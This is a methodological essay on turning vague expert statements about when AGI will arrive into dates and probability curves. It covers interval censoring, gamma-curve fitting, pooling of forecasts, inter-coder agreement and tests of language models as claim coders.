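To find the earliest possible group median, the coder gives each speaker the earliest year in their interval. In order, these years are 2026, 2026, 2040 and 2045, and the midpoint of the middle two is 2033. The latest years are 2045, 2056, 2100 and never, and the midpoint of the middle two is 2078, so the group median could be anywhere between 2033 and 2078. The mean has no upper limit because the interval for "not before 2040" has no end.

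The range spans 45 years because the four people said so little. We can still conclude that two of the four think AGI will probably have arrived by 2056, whatever the other two believe. The range also stays at 2033 to 2078 if "about 2045" means that the speaker's median could be anywhere from 2040 to 2050.

The early end of the range, a median of 2026, is implausible because someone who thought AGI would probably arrive this year would be unlikely to say "by 2100". A coder could assume that this speaker's median is no earlier than 2040, which narrows the range to 2040–2078. The 2040 cutoff is a guess, as Armstrong's midpoints were, but readers can see how it changes the range and reject it if they disagree.

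Adding a statement can either narrow or widen the range, so one clear forecast can be more useful than several vague ones. If a fifth person says "about 2045", the original range shrinks to 2040–2056. If the fifth person instead says "not before 2040", the original range widens to 2040–2100.

All this assumes that the speakers mean "probably". If the first speaker had said that AGI "could" arrive within 30 years, her median might be after 2056, and the coder would have to leave the interval open at both ends.

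### The same problem in medicine

Medical researchers often know a date only within limits. If a scan in June shows no tumour and a scan in December shows one, the tumour returned between the two. Statisticians call such data interval-censored. If the tumour is already there at the first scan, the researchers know only the latest date it could have returned, and the data are left-censored. If the patient leaves the study in good health, the researchers know only the earliest date, and the data are right-censored.

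AGI statements fit the same scheme, with the speaker's median in place of the tumour's return. "Within 30 years" is left-censored, "not before 2040" is right-censored, and "about 2045" is an exact observation. Korley (2025), in *Robust Survival Estimation under Interval Censoring*, sets out the mathematics for medical data. For AGI, let F(t) be the share of speakers whose median date is t or earlier. The probability of each kind of statement is then:

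- deadline R: F(R)
- earliest date L: 1 − F(L)
- range from L to R: F(R) − F(L)

An exact date contributes the probability of that date. Multiplying the contributions gives the probability of the whole set of statements, and the statistician chooses the curve F that maximizes it. F describes how opinion varies among speakers, so F(2050) = 60 percent would mean that 60 percent of speakers have a median arrival date of 2050 or earlier, not that AGI has a 60 percent chance of arriving by then.

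The Turnbull estimator is a standard way to find the curve without assuming a particular shape. For the four statements from 2026, it puts all the weight on 2045, because that year is compatible with every statement. It therefore estimates that all four speakers have the same median, although only one of them named it.

The method is easier to follow when no single year fits everyone. Suppose the first person had said "within nine years", so her median is at most 2035. The estimator now puts weight in two places, 2026–2035 and 2045, starting with half in each. "Within nine years" counts toward the early period, while "not before 2040" and "about 2045" count toward 2045. "By 2100" fits both, so the estimator splits it equally. This gives the early period 1.5 of the four statements, or 37.5 percent. In the next round, the estimator splits "by 2100" in the new proportions, which gives the early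 period 1.375 statements, or 34.4 percent. With further rounds, the weights settle at one third for the early period and two thirds for 2045.

Coders of AGI statements read "within 30 years" as either the midpoint or the end of the interval. Medical statisticians have also studied these shortcuts. Korley warns that treating either point as the exact date can cause severe bias. *Penalized Likelihood‐Based Estimation of Stratified Semiparametric Cox Models Under Partly Interval Censoring* (2026) reports that the bias from midpoints doesn't necessarily shrink as the number of patients grows, though it should shrink as the intervals get shorter. Collecting more statements like "within 30 years" may therefore not reduce this bias.

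Midpoints distort the answers to some questions less than others. *Estimation of colorectal adenoma recurrence with dependent censoring* (2009) found that they could mislead about the early part of a trial but gave an unbiased estimate of how many patients had relapsed by its end, provided the timing of check-ups was unrelated to the relapses. Likewise, if every speaker's range ends before 2100, midpoints can't distort the number who expect AGI by 2100, though they can badly distort the number who expect it by 2035.

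The condition about timing is a serious obstacle for AGI statements. A clinic can schedule scans without knowing when a tumour will return, but speakers choose their dates based on what they believe. Someone with a median of 2032 is more likely to say "by 2040" than "by 2100". The standard Turnbull estimator ignores this and treats "by 2100" as equally likely to come from anyone whose median is before 2100. The simple bounds of 2033 and 2078 don't need this assumption, which is one reason they are so much wider.

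Nobody appears to have applied survival analysis to AGI statements. The edited MIRI list would be a natural place to start, because each statement's maxIY and minPY are already the ends of an interval. If the maxIY is missing, the interval begins on the date of the statement, and if the minPY is missing, it has no end.

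## Estimating a full distribution from one or two stated points

An expert's median date, even when the coder knows it exactly, is only one point on the expert's arrival distribution. Someone comparing experts may also want each one's probability of AGI by 2030, including for experts who never mentioned that year. Analysts estimate such figures by choosing a family of curves, finding the member that best fits the expert's stated points, and reading the missing probabilities off it. Much of the resulting forecast may therefore come from the analyst's choice of family rather than from the expert.

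### The gamma distribution

Most researchers who have done this for AI timelines chose the gamma distribution, a standard curve for waiting times. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of AI researchers, fitted one to each person's answers. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues did the same in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), which reports the 2023 survey with medians of 2047 and 2116. The curve suits the subject because it starts at zero on the day of the forecast and has a tail that covers late years.

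A gamma distribution has two parameters, shape (k) and scale (θ). Suppose AGI requires several breakthroughs in sequence, and each has the same constant chance per year once the previous one has arrived. The wait for the last breakthrough then follows a gamma distribution whose shape is the number of breakthroughs and whose scale is the average wait for each. A shape of 1 gives the constant yearly chance used earlier for "likely within ten years". With a shape of 4, AGI is unlikely to come very early, because four breakthroughs have to happen first, and it is also less likely to come very late, because long and short waits partly cancel out. The shape needn't be a whole number, but if it isn't, it no longer represents a number of breakthroughs.

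The probability density t years from now is

f(t) = t^(k−1) × e^(−t/θ) ÷ (Γ(k) × θ^k)

where Γ(k) is a constant that depends on the shape and equals (k − 1)! for whole numbers. Adding up the density from now until year t gives F(t), the probability that AGI has arrived by then. If x stands for t/θ, this comes to:

- shape 1: F(t) = 1 − e^(−x)
- shape 4: F(t) = 1 − e^(−x) × (1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6)

Analysts usually pick the gamma curve's shape and scale by least squares. They square the gap between the expert's probability and the curve's at each stated point, then choose the curve with the smallest total. *A Least-Squares Approach to Sample-Based Prior Elicitation* (2026) describes this as the standard way to fit a distribution to what experts report in any field. If the expert gave two points, one gamma curve passes through both. Infinitely many curves pass through a single point, and usually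 none passes through all of three.

### One point doesn't fix the curve

Suppose an expert says in 2026 that there is a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2035, nine years away. An analyst wants to estimate the expert's probability of AGI by 2029, three years away.

With a shape of 1, F(t) reaches 50 percent when x is 0.693. That has to happen at nine years, so the scale is 9 ÷ 0.693, or about 13 years. After three years x is 0.231, and F(t) is 20.6 percent. With a shape of 4, F(t) reaches 50 percent when x is 3.672, so the scale is 9 ÷ 3.672, or about 2.45 years. After three years x is 1.224, and F(t) is 3.6 percent.

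| Shape | AGI by 2029 | By 2035 | By 2044 | Year the curve reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.6% | 50% | 75% | 2056 |
| 2 | 10.9% | 50% | 85% | 2047 |
| 4 | 3.6% | 50% | 93% | 2042 |

All three curves fit everything the expert said. But a minister who hears that the expert gives AGI a 1-in-5 chance of arriving by 2029 would probably act differently from one who hears 1 in 28.

If the stated probability isn't 50 percent, the shape also affects the median. In the earlier example of "likely within ten years", coding "likely" as 73 percent and assuming a constant yearly chance put the median in April 2032. With a shape of 4, the median is May 2034.

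To help settle the shape, the analyst could ask a second question: how likely would the expert think AGI was by 2035 if 2029 passed without it? If her curve has a shape of 1, her probability should fall from 50 to 37 percent. If it has a shape of 4, it should fall only to 48 percent, because she already thought AGI was unlikely by 2029. Most experts who speak in public are never asked such a question.

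### Epoch AI's review and Karnofsky's forecast

The best-documented attempt to fill in missing figures in individual forecasts is a literature review of AI timelines by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI trends. Epoch wanted the same six figures for every forecast: the probability by 2030, 2050 and 2100, and the years at which the probability reached 10, 50 and 90 percent. Where a forecaster hadn't given a figure, Epoch took it from a fitted gamma curve and printed it in italics. The review used a Metaculus forecast from October 2022, when the median was 2039, and other forecasts updated by early 2023. Grace and colleagues report that the Metaculus median had dropped to 2031 by 2025.

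One of the forecasters was Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky (2021) put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10 percent by 2036, about 50 percent by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. Epoch fitted its curve to the 2060 and 2100 points and ignored the 2036 one. The fitted curve reaches 10 percent in 2024 and 24 percent by 2030.

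The early figures are so high because Karnofsky's probability rises by only about 17 points in the forty years after 2060. A gamma curve must eventually approach 100 percent, so one that rises this slowly has a very long tail. With a median of 2060, it can have such a tail only if it rises steeply at the start. A curve starting in 2022 with a shape parameter of about 0.5 closely reproduces Epoch's figures. When the shape parameter is below 1, the probability per year is highest at the start and falls from then on.

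Epoch's curve gives about 32 percent by 2036. This is consistent with Karnofsky's "more than 10 percent", which is only a lower bound, so Epoch couldn't have fitted it as an exact point. But Karnofsky almost certainly had a number below 32 percent in mind. In *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*, he described a survey result of roughly 20 percent by 2036, 50 percent by 2060 and 70 percent by 2100, and said that these figures matched his own. Someone who gives 20 percent by 2036 can't give 24 percent by 2030. Karnofsky had also written that steady economic growth made him especially sceptical of forecasts for 2036 and earlier, the years when the fitted curve rises fastest.

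Other curves pass through the same two points. The table adds two common families, the Weibull and the log-normal, as well as a gamma curve that allows for transformative AI never arriving.

| Curve, counted from 2022 | By 2030 | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 | Reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma, as fitted by Epoch | 24% | 32% | 50% | 67% | 2240s |
| Weibull | 23% | 31% | 50% | 67% | About 2270 |
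| Log-normal | 18% | 27% | 50% | 67% | About 2345 |
| Gamma of shape 2, with 30% on "never" | 7% | 17% | 50% | 67% | Never |

The last curve agrees with all three of Karnofsky's statements and is close to the 20 percent he accepted for 2036, yet its figure for 2030 is less than a third of Epoch's. It puts nearly all of the remaining third of his probability on "never", though he may have expected a late arrival instead. His statement doesn't distinguish between the two, but Epoch's family of curves rules out "never". *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a survey of machine learning researchers that also fitted gamma curves, notes that some respondents may think human-level AI will never come and warns readers to be careful with the far end of its curves.

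Epoch said that its fitted values had "an important subjective component" and that it expected them to misrepresent the forecasters' beliefs in some important ways, a warning it repeated beside Karnofsky's figures. It also cautioned that the forecasts concerned different events. Karnofsky was forecasting AI that could automate nearly all the work of advancing science and technology, while the forecasting team Samotsvety was forecasting a system able to pass a demanding version of the Turing test.

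These warnings are easily lost when someone copies a number out of the table. The table lists a probability for 2100 of 97 percent for Ajeya Cotra and 67 percent for Karnofsky, but only Karnofsky stated his figure. Cotra's last stated point was 60 percent by 2050, and the other 37 percentage points come from the curve. Their apparent sharp disagreement about the long run may therefore not be real, because we can't tell from Cotra's forecast whether she thought transformative AI might never arrive.

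Epoch left out forecasts that came with less explanation or were hard to summarize as probabilities, and named Kokotajlo's as an example. This avoided fitting curves to forecasts with very little detail, but it also removed an unusually early forecast. From late 2022, Kokotajlo's median was 2027, while the medians in Epoch's table of personal and group judgments ranged from 2039 to 2060.

### How much the choice of curve matters

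For large groups, the choice of curve seems to matter little. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalysed the 2023 survey, in which each respondent gave three points. It replaced the gamma distribution with custom curves that pass through all three points, and the combined forecast hardly changed.

Adamczewski found that least squares produced extremely poor fits for more than 15 percent of the individual responses he examined. When a gamma curve couldn't match all three points, the method often matched two and missed the third badly. One respondent had given a 90 percent chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98 percent. Least squares treats this error of about ten percentage points as no worse than turning 50 percent into 60, even though the fitted curve reduced the chance of a longer wait from one in ten to one in 5,000.

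Adamczewski recommends measuring the misfit by log loss instead. If p is the stated probability and q is the curve's, the loss at each point is

−[p × ln(q) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − q)]

Expected log loss is smallest when the fitted curve's probability, q, equals the expert's stated probability, p. Moving q from 90 to 99.98 percent when p is 90 percent raises the expected loss by 0.53, while moving it from 50 to 60 percent when p is 50 percent raises it by 0.02. An analyst who uses log loss will therefore avoid curves that turn an expert's doubt into near-certainty.

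His finding about the combined forecast is reassuring for surveys with thousands of respondents, where most fits are acceptable. It offers little reassurance about a chart of a dozen named experts, because each curve represents one person's forecast. Fitting every stated point exactly doesn't solve this problem when there are only two points. Epoch's curve for Karnofsky, for example, matched both of the points it used.

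Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, also abandoned the gamma distribution. They surveyed AI researchers and the American public about when AI will have experiences of its own. For each person, they tried several kinds of curve until one matched all the answers, and they excluded people whose answers none of the curves matched. Some respondents had given probabilities for 2024, 2034 and 2100, and others had given the years at which they would reach 10, 50 and 90 percent. The curves fitted to these two groups give similar average probabilities for 2050, at 50 and 53 percent, but differ for 2025, at 20 and 4 percent. The wording of the questions may explain part of this gap. But the second group had given no answers about the time before their 10 percent year, so their probabilities for that period came only from the fitted curves.

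Analysts in other fields face the same difficulty and seldom check how much their choice of distribution matters. *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters* (2025) reviewed 41 publications in which medical researchers had turned experts' opinions into distributions for clinical trials. Only one reported comparing several distributions, although a widely used guide recommends it. Researchers often seem to have kept poorly fitting distributions to make the mathematics easier.

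*The dangers of using three-number summaries to estimate unknown standard deviations* (2026) discusses a method that fits several families of distributions to three published numbers and keeps the closest fit. This works if one of the families resembles the true distribution. With only two numbers, the method can't choose between families, since gamma, Weibull and log-normal curves all fit Karnofsky's two points perfectly.

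*A Least-Squares Approach to Sample-Based Prior Elicitation* proposes that experts give examples of possible values and rate how plausible each one is, which may be more promising than estimating a distribution from one or two stated points. An AGI forecaster could rate how plausible she finds 2028, 2035 and 2060 as arrival dates, and her ratings would directly show the shape of her curve. This method can't be applied to statements that people have already made. For those, an analyst can at least draw several possible curves and clearly mark the points the expert stated.

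### Pooling the curves

After estimating a curve for each expert, analysts often combine the curves into one. The simplest way, used in the 2017 survey and its successors, is to average the probabilities for each year, which statisticians call linear pooling. The main alternative is the geometric mean of odds. The analyst converts each probability p into odds, p ÷ (1 − p), multiplies the odds together, takes the nth root for n experts, and converts the result back into a probability.

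Suppose one expert gives AGI a 1 percent chance of arriving by 2030 and another gives it 50 percent. The average of the two probabilities is 25.5 percent. Another way to combine them is to take the geometric mean of their odds, which are 1/99 and 1. The square root of their product is about 0.1005, and converting that back to a probability (0.1005 ÷ 1.1005) gives about 9 percent.

The two methods differ most when someone is very confident. If the first expert lowers her estimate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, the average barely moves, from 25.5 to 25.05 percent, but the geometric mean of odds falls from 9 to 3 percent. The average therefore makes little use of her estimate if she is well informed, while the geometric mean lets her distort the group's figure if she is overconfident. If she says 0 percent, the geometric mean is 0 whatever anyone else thinks. Adamczewski couldn't use the method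 for the survey because many respondents had answered 0 or 100 percent. Replacing the zeros with a small number doesn't solve the problem, because the result depends heavily on the number chosen, as the difference between 1 percent and 0.1 percent shows.

The right method depends on what the forecasts represent. If only one of the two experts is right and nobody can tell which, the chance of AGI by 2030 is half of 1 percent plus half of 50 percent, or 25.5 percent. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for averaging probabilities when someone trusts the experts but doesn't know which to believe. Epoch used a weighted average for forecasts from formal models for a similar reason: each model rests on its own assumptions, and the weights can represent the chance that those assumptions hold.

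Epoch combined personal judgments using a weighted geometric mean of odds, reasoning that each forecaster had already considered everything. In tests on questions with known answers, this method has tended to be somewhat more accurate than averaging. It also gives the same result whether experts update on new evidence before or after the analyst pools their forecasts. Under averaging, a discovery that doubles both experts' odds puts the group at 34 percent if they update first and at 41 percent if the analyst pools first.

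Analysts can also take medians. Adamczewski preferred, with very little confidence, to take the median probability for each year, partly because this gives the same curve as taking the median year for each probability. *Forecasting AI Progress* took the median shape and median scale across respondents. This gave a steeper curve than averaging but almost the same 50 percent date.

When forecasters have given plenty of detail, refitting and pooling their forecasts changes little. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* lists Samotsvety's combined forecast as 31 percent by 2030 and 63 percent by 2050. Epoch's review gives 28 and 60 percent for the same years, based on Atkinson's work fitting a gamma curve to each member's forecast and pooling the curves by the geometric mean of odds.

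When experts give less information, an analyst's guess about one person can noticeably change the group estimate. Epoch's pool of judgments gave a 25 percent probability by 2030, with Karnofsky weighted at 12 percent. Replacing his fitted 24 percent with the 7 percent from the curve that allows for "never" would lower the pooled estimate to about 22 percent.

The geometric mean of odds can magnify the effect of such guesses. An analyst might pool the expert who said in 2026 only that AGI has a 50 percent chance by 2035 with a colleague who gives it 20 percent by 2027. The first expert's fitted probability by 2027 is 7.4 percent with a shape of 1 and 0.08 percent with a shape of 4. Averaging the two experts' probabilities gives 14 percent with the first shape and 10 percent with the second. The geometric mean of odds gives 12.4 percent and 1.4 percent, so the analyst's choice of shape changes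 the group's forecast by a factor of almost nine.

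## Trackers, category schemes and language models as coders

Most people who collect AGI timelines today record one date or range for each expert, sort quotations by year, or put experts into groups such as "sceptics", rather than fitting curves. Few publish a written coding rule or ask a second person to check their work, and some of the dates attributed to experts are ones they never gave.

### A tracker of repeated forecasts

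In April 2026, FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* charted how 15 timelines had changed since 2023. Thirteen belong to individuals, including Kokotajlo, Cotra, Bengio and Hassabis. The other two come from the Metaculus community and from FutureSearch itself, which sells AI research and forecasting tools.

The chart includes only forecasters who had published at least two precise forecasts with confidence intervals, using roughly the same definition of AGI, so it excludes vague statements. The post's author notes that most famous people in AI don't make specific predictions, and that those who do seldom update them. The chart shows medians, but the post doesn't explain how its author found one for Hassabis, who usually gives a range without a probability.

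The shared definition is that AI can do most purely cognitive labour better, faster and more cheaply than people. The author admits that this is a stretch for some forecasters and included everyone who seemed close enough. This makes it risky to compare different people's dates. It is less of a problem for the main findings, which compare each person's date with their own earlier one. Between 2023 and early 2025 most forecasters moved their dates earlier, though Tamay Besiroglu, for example, did not. During 2025 Kokotajlo, Lifland, Amodei, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and the Metaculus community all moved later, and only Benjamin Todd moved earlier. Everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved earlier.

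For simplicity, the chart rounds the date of each forecast to one of four points (about 2023, early 2025, late 2025 and April 2026), so a forecast from January 2026 can appear under late 2025. The rounding hardly affects the overall pattern, but it weakens the author's explanation that people's forecasts moved later while xAI, Meta and Google's Gemini were leading and earlier once Anthropic was. Testing that explanation would require knowing whether each person changed their mind before or after particular models came out.

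### Quotations sorted by year

Jessica Taylor keeps each speaker's words in her yearly LessWrong lists and adds only a target year. She favours specific predictions about the near future, which she can check sooner, but she also includes vague ones. *2023 in AI predictions* includes, "for the sake of completeness", some entries that she wasn't sure how to interpret. In the 2025 list, she filed most ranges under their last year. The table compares some of her headings with the midpoints given by Armstrong's rule for the MIRI data.

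| Wording in 2025 | Heading in the list | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis: "probably like 3-5 years away" | 2030 | 2029 |
| Kokotajlo: "in the next 5-10 years" | 2035 | 2032 |
| Ilya Sutskever: "Five to twenty" | 2045 | 2037 |
| Steven Byrnes: "probably 5 to 25 years" | 2050 | 2040 |
| Andrew Ng: "decades away or longer" | 2045 | None |
| *AI as Normal Technology*: "on the timescale of decades" | 2035 | None |

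The last year of a range is a sensible heading in a list meant for checking predictions, since nobody can mark "5 to 25 years" false until 25 years have passed. But a reader who takes the headings for expected dates will place Byrnes ten years later than the midpoint rule would. The last two rows show the same word, "decades", under headings ten years apart. A heading can even reverse what someone meant, as with Reddy's "at least 18 months away", which only rules out an early date but appears under 2026 as if she had predicted AGI for that year.

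Taylor had mistakenly put a prediction by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, under 2035. A reader asked where the date came from, because Forethought expected a century of progress in the decade after transformative AI arrives, whenever that is. Taylor explained that Forethought had asked readers to imagine everything they would expect by 2125 happening over ten years, and she had assumed the ten years started now. She replaced the entry with Forethought's claim that the biggest training runs could grow roughly 10,000-fold before reaching power and other limits, "likely well within a decade from now", which does support 2035. Readers can catch such mistakes more easily when a list prints the quotation under the year.

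### One expert, several dates

Many collections give only the date. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* (El Louadi and Ben Romdhane, 2025) lists AGI dates for seven experts or teams, with sources as vague as "Various statements (2025)". *Timelines to AGI*, by the campaign group PauseAI, gives ranges for Hinton and Bengio. The *AI Prediction Scorecard* from inhumain, an anonymous website, marks predictions as wrong or still pending. These collections often differ on the same person's predictions.

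| Expert | El Louadi and Ben Romdhane | Taylor's quotations | PauseAI | inhumain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | 2028–2030 | | 2028–2053 | |
| Hassabis | 2030–2035 | 2028–2030 | | 2028–2033 (said in 2023) |
| Musk | 2029 | Superintelligence by the end of 2026 | | AGI by 2026, superintelligence by 2029 |
| Altman | 2027–2029 | Probably by January 2029 | | About 2032 |

In 2023, Hinton said general-purpose AI "may be 20 years away or less", which means by 2043. One range in the table ends in 2030, 13 years earlier, and the other in 2053, ten years later. He may have named 2028 to 2030 after 2023, but the listed source, "Various statements", is too vague to check. PauseAI adds that he once expected to wait "at least" until 2070, but by his own account he had expected 20 to 50 years, a range that starts in 2043 if counted from 2023.

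One range given for Hassabis starts in 2030, and another ends that year. Belsunces Gonçalves quotes him as saying in June 2025 that AGI "will begin to happen in 2030", which could fit either range. The table about AGI lists 2029 for Musk, but that may be his date for superintelligence. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane describe Musk's predictions as consistent, although he had predicted AI smarter than any human for 2025 and then for 2026 at the latest.

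The scorecard's 2032 date for Altman comes from his phrase "a few thousand days", which it converts to roughly eight years, or about three thousand days. It also applies the date to AGI, although Altman was writing about superintelligence. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane cite a 2024 blog post for a date of 2027–2029. If they mean the same essay, they took "a few thousand" to be fewer than two thousand. The scorecard also marks Altman wrong for suggesting in 2023 that AGI could come by 2025. It describes "could be" as equivocal but criticizes the claim for shaping market expectations. That may be a fair criticism of Altman, but his claim that AGI could come by 2025 isn't false just because it didn't.

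PauseAI gives Bengio's range for AGI as 2028 to 2043, which is 5 to 20 years from 2023, and calls it a 90 percent confidence interval. Other accounts attach 95 percent to the same range. If he split the remaining probability evenly between earlier and later, the chance of AGI coming after 2043 or never is 5 percent with the 90 percent interval and 2.5 percent with the 95 percent interval.

Two of Bengio's remarks from 2023, collected in Improve the News' *Claims from Yoshua Bengio*, don't settle the matter. In July he expected superhuman AI "between a few years and a couple of decades" from then, and in December he said losing control of AI was "five years at least, maybe 20" away. The remarks concern different events, and neither has a confidence level. Bengio has also defined "superhuman" as outperforming humans on "a vast array of tasks" rather than all tasks. A coder who combined the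 range from one remark, the event from the other and the percentage from a third source would record a forecast that Bengio never made.

### Short, medium, long or sceptical

A coder who distrusts dates can sort people into groups instead. She might call a timeline short if its median is less than ten years away, medium if 10 to 25 years away and long if further off, and keep "sceptical" for people who think AGI will never come. Nobody seems to have published such a scheme for AGI with written boundaries. Existing labels are looser, such as "Distant (unspecified)" in Qureshi's table. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane label Hassabis's view "balanced" and LeCun's "most skeptical". They call Amodei's timeline "conservative", though it begins earlier than any other in their table.

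Sorting people into groups preserves the rough order of their views without implying that anyone knows the year. It also lets researchers include someone who rejects AGI and so has no date to plot. Some one-sided statements become easier to code. For example, "not before 2040", said in 2026, can't be a short timeline, even though its median is unknown. But "within 30 years" could be short, medium or long, so the scheme also needs a group for unclear cases.

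Grouping hides differences within a group. Kokotajlo's move from 2028 to December 2030 would not show up, and neither would the four years between him and Lifland in January 2026, because all three medians count as short. People can also change groups without changing their minds. Legg's median of 2028 was 17 years away in 2011 and three years away in 2025, so he would go from medium to short. Boundaries fixed to calendar years would prevent these shifts.

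"Sceptical" is the least reliable group, because people use the word for doubts about present methods as well as doubts about AGI. Byrnes thinks AI needs a new paradigm, but he estimates that it will arrive in 5 to 25 years, which could make his timeline short. In 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described the remaining problems as difficult but said AGI felt about a decade away.

Researchers can also sort statements by how well anyone could check them. Kannan, Banafar and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do Companies Deliver on Their IPO Claims?* for forward-looking claims that companies made when they went public. A claim is directly verifiable if it names a measurable outcome, indirectly verifiable if later evidence could bear on it but it sets no precise benchmark, and aspirational if nothing outside the company could confirm it. By this scheme, Taelin's bet on an algorithm that proves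 theorems as well as he does is directly verifiable, and Altman's "eve of the singularity" is close to aspirational. These labels let coders record how vague a statement is without guessing what the speaker believed.

### How often two coders agree

If a second coder working independently would have grouped many of the statements differently, the groups reflect the coder's judgment as much as the experts' views. Here is how two hypothetical coders sorted 100 statements.

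| | Coder B: short | Coder B: long | Coder B: unclear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Coder A: short** | 40 | 4 | 6 | 50 |
| **Coder A: long** | 3 | 20 | 7 | 30 |
| **Coder A: unclear** | 7 | 6 | 7 | 20 |
| **Total** | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 40 + 20 + 7 statements, or 67 percent. Some of that is luck. If both had handed out labels at random in the same proportions, they would have agreed on "short" 25 percent of the time (0.5 × 0.5), on "long" 9 percent and on "unclear" 4 percent, which makes 38 percent. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, measures how much of the remaining distance they covered:

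kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.67 − 0.38) ÷ (1 − 0.38), or 0.47, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. It doesn't show which categories the coders disagreed on. Of the 33 statements that at least one coder called unclear, they agreed on only seven.

Correcting for chance matters most when one group dominates. If each coder calls 90 of the 100 statements short and the other ten long, and they agree on 90, their raw agreement is 90 percent. Chance alone would give 82 percent (0.9² + 0.1²), so kappa is only 0.44. A collection of mostly short timelines will show high raw agreement even if the coders are careless with the other statements.

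Kannan and colleagues had three people code 50 prospectuses by topic, such as market opportunity or company culture. Where all three had marked the same passage, they chose the same topic 91 percent of the time. If they used the five topics in about the same proportions as in the final data, the version of kappa for several coders is about 0.92, which is very high. But both figures cover only passages that all three had recognised as claims, so they leave out any disagreement over what counts as a claim. Anyone collecting AGI statements faces that question with every interview.

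Neither FutureSearch nor Taylor reports a second coder. Even a high kappa wouldn't prove their dates right, since two coders can make the same mistake. For example, both might well have misread Forethought's "ten years".

### Scoring Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

The most careful hand-coding of vague technological predictions covers three science fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* describes the study, which he commissioned from the research firm Arb. He chose the three because they were famous for their fiction, not because their forecasts had come true. Arb searched 475 files, about a third of the writers' non-fiction, and ignored their novels. Its scorers judged each prediction right, wrong or ambiguous, and rated its difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (no trend to go on).

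Most of the predictions had no clear date. Arb generally assigned these the average time span of the same writer's dated predictions. This assumes that writers have the same time span in mind whether or not they state one. Applying this rule to AGI would mean dating Altman's remark about the singularity by his other forecasts, which would erase any difference between his vague and precise statements.

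Arb's hit rates leave out the ambiguous predictions. The last two columns show the hit rates if we count all of them as wrong or all as right. The figures cover predictions at least 30 years ahead.

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous | Hit rate | Ambiguous counted as wrong | Ambiguous counted as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% | 56% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% | 54% |
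| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% | 39% |

Heinlein ranks last however we count the ambiguous cases, but the order of the other two depends on how we count them. Even some precise predictions are ambiguous. Only ten of Asimov's 66 predictions were difficult, about technology and clearly dated. Of those ten, five were right, one was wrong and four were still ambiguous, so his hit rate is 83 percent if we exclude the ambiguous ones and 50 percent if we count them as misses.

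The scores also depend on how much context a coder considers. In 1949 Heinlein wrote that space travel would come "much sooner" than in fifty years. Arb marked this wrong because in the surrounding passage Heinlein imagines old people retiring to the Moon, which implies mass travel. One reader objected that the sentence itself mentions only space travel, and Sputnik launched eight years later. Arb offered $5 for every spreadsheet cell it changed after a complaint, which was a cheap substitute for a second coder.

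Arb did not code how confident the writers were. Karnofsky cared more about whether they could make interesting predictions that came true than about whether they knew their own limits. Coding AGI timelines the same way would capture the predicted dates but omit the writers' confidence in them, which a coder also wants to record.

Others drop vague predictions. The programmer Dan Luu, who scored a different set of futurists, gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3 percent but found John Naisbitt's predictions too vague to score. A table of percentages would therefore omit Naisbitt, even though Luu thought he had probably done better than all but one of the others on the big picture.

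### Language models as coders

Arb's study took about eight person-weeks, three of them spent finding and scoring predictions in the collected texts. In early 2025, Spicer's *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* tested language models on that part of the work, using one newspaper article by Asimov. OpenAI's GPT-4o found anywhere from 6 to 17 predictions, even on settings meant to make its answers repeatable. OpenAI's o1 was more consistent, finding 12 to 17. In a typical run, the model found 10 of the 14 predictions in Arb's data and gave 7 of those 10 the same score as Arb. Spicer had adjusted the instructions to bring the scores closer to Arb's, which makes the match look better than it would on a new text. Asimov's predictions were also fairly explicit, and Spicer named implicit ones as the biggest open question.

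Studies from 2026 test newer models on related tasks. *Inductive Claims Extraction at Scale* used a model to list the claims made in tweets about politics and the football World Cup. *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket* used Claude Sonnet 5 to find news sentences that cite prediction-market odds. Kannan and colleagues ran ten models on their prospectuses. In the table, precision is the share of items found by the model that humans accepted, and recall is the share of items found by humans that the model also found.

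| Task | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| List the claims in tweets | *Inductive Claims Extraction at Scale* | Precision 87–89% |
| Spot sentences that cite market odds | *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket* | Precision 98–99% |
| Find forward-looking claims in a prospectus | Kannan and colleagues | Precision 2–17%, recall 18–83% |
| Assign a topic to a claim already found | Kannan and colleagues | 57–77% correct |
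| Judge whether the claim came true | Kannan and colleagues | 18–44% correct |

The models do much better with a short text and a narrow question than when they have to search a long document. An average prospectus is about 208,000 tokens (words or parts of words) long, while an average claim is 37. The model with the highest recall would find about 84 of the 101 claims in a typical filing but flag about 510 passages, so a person would have to discard more than 400. Some of those extra passages may be real claims, because the reference data kept only passages that at least two of the three human coders had marked. The ten models included none of the strongest available in November 2026, which may do better.

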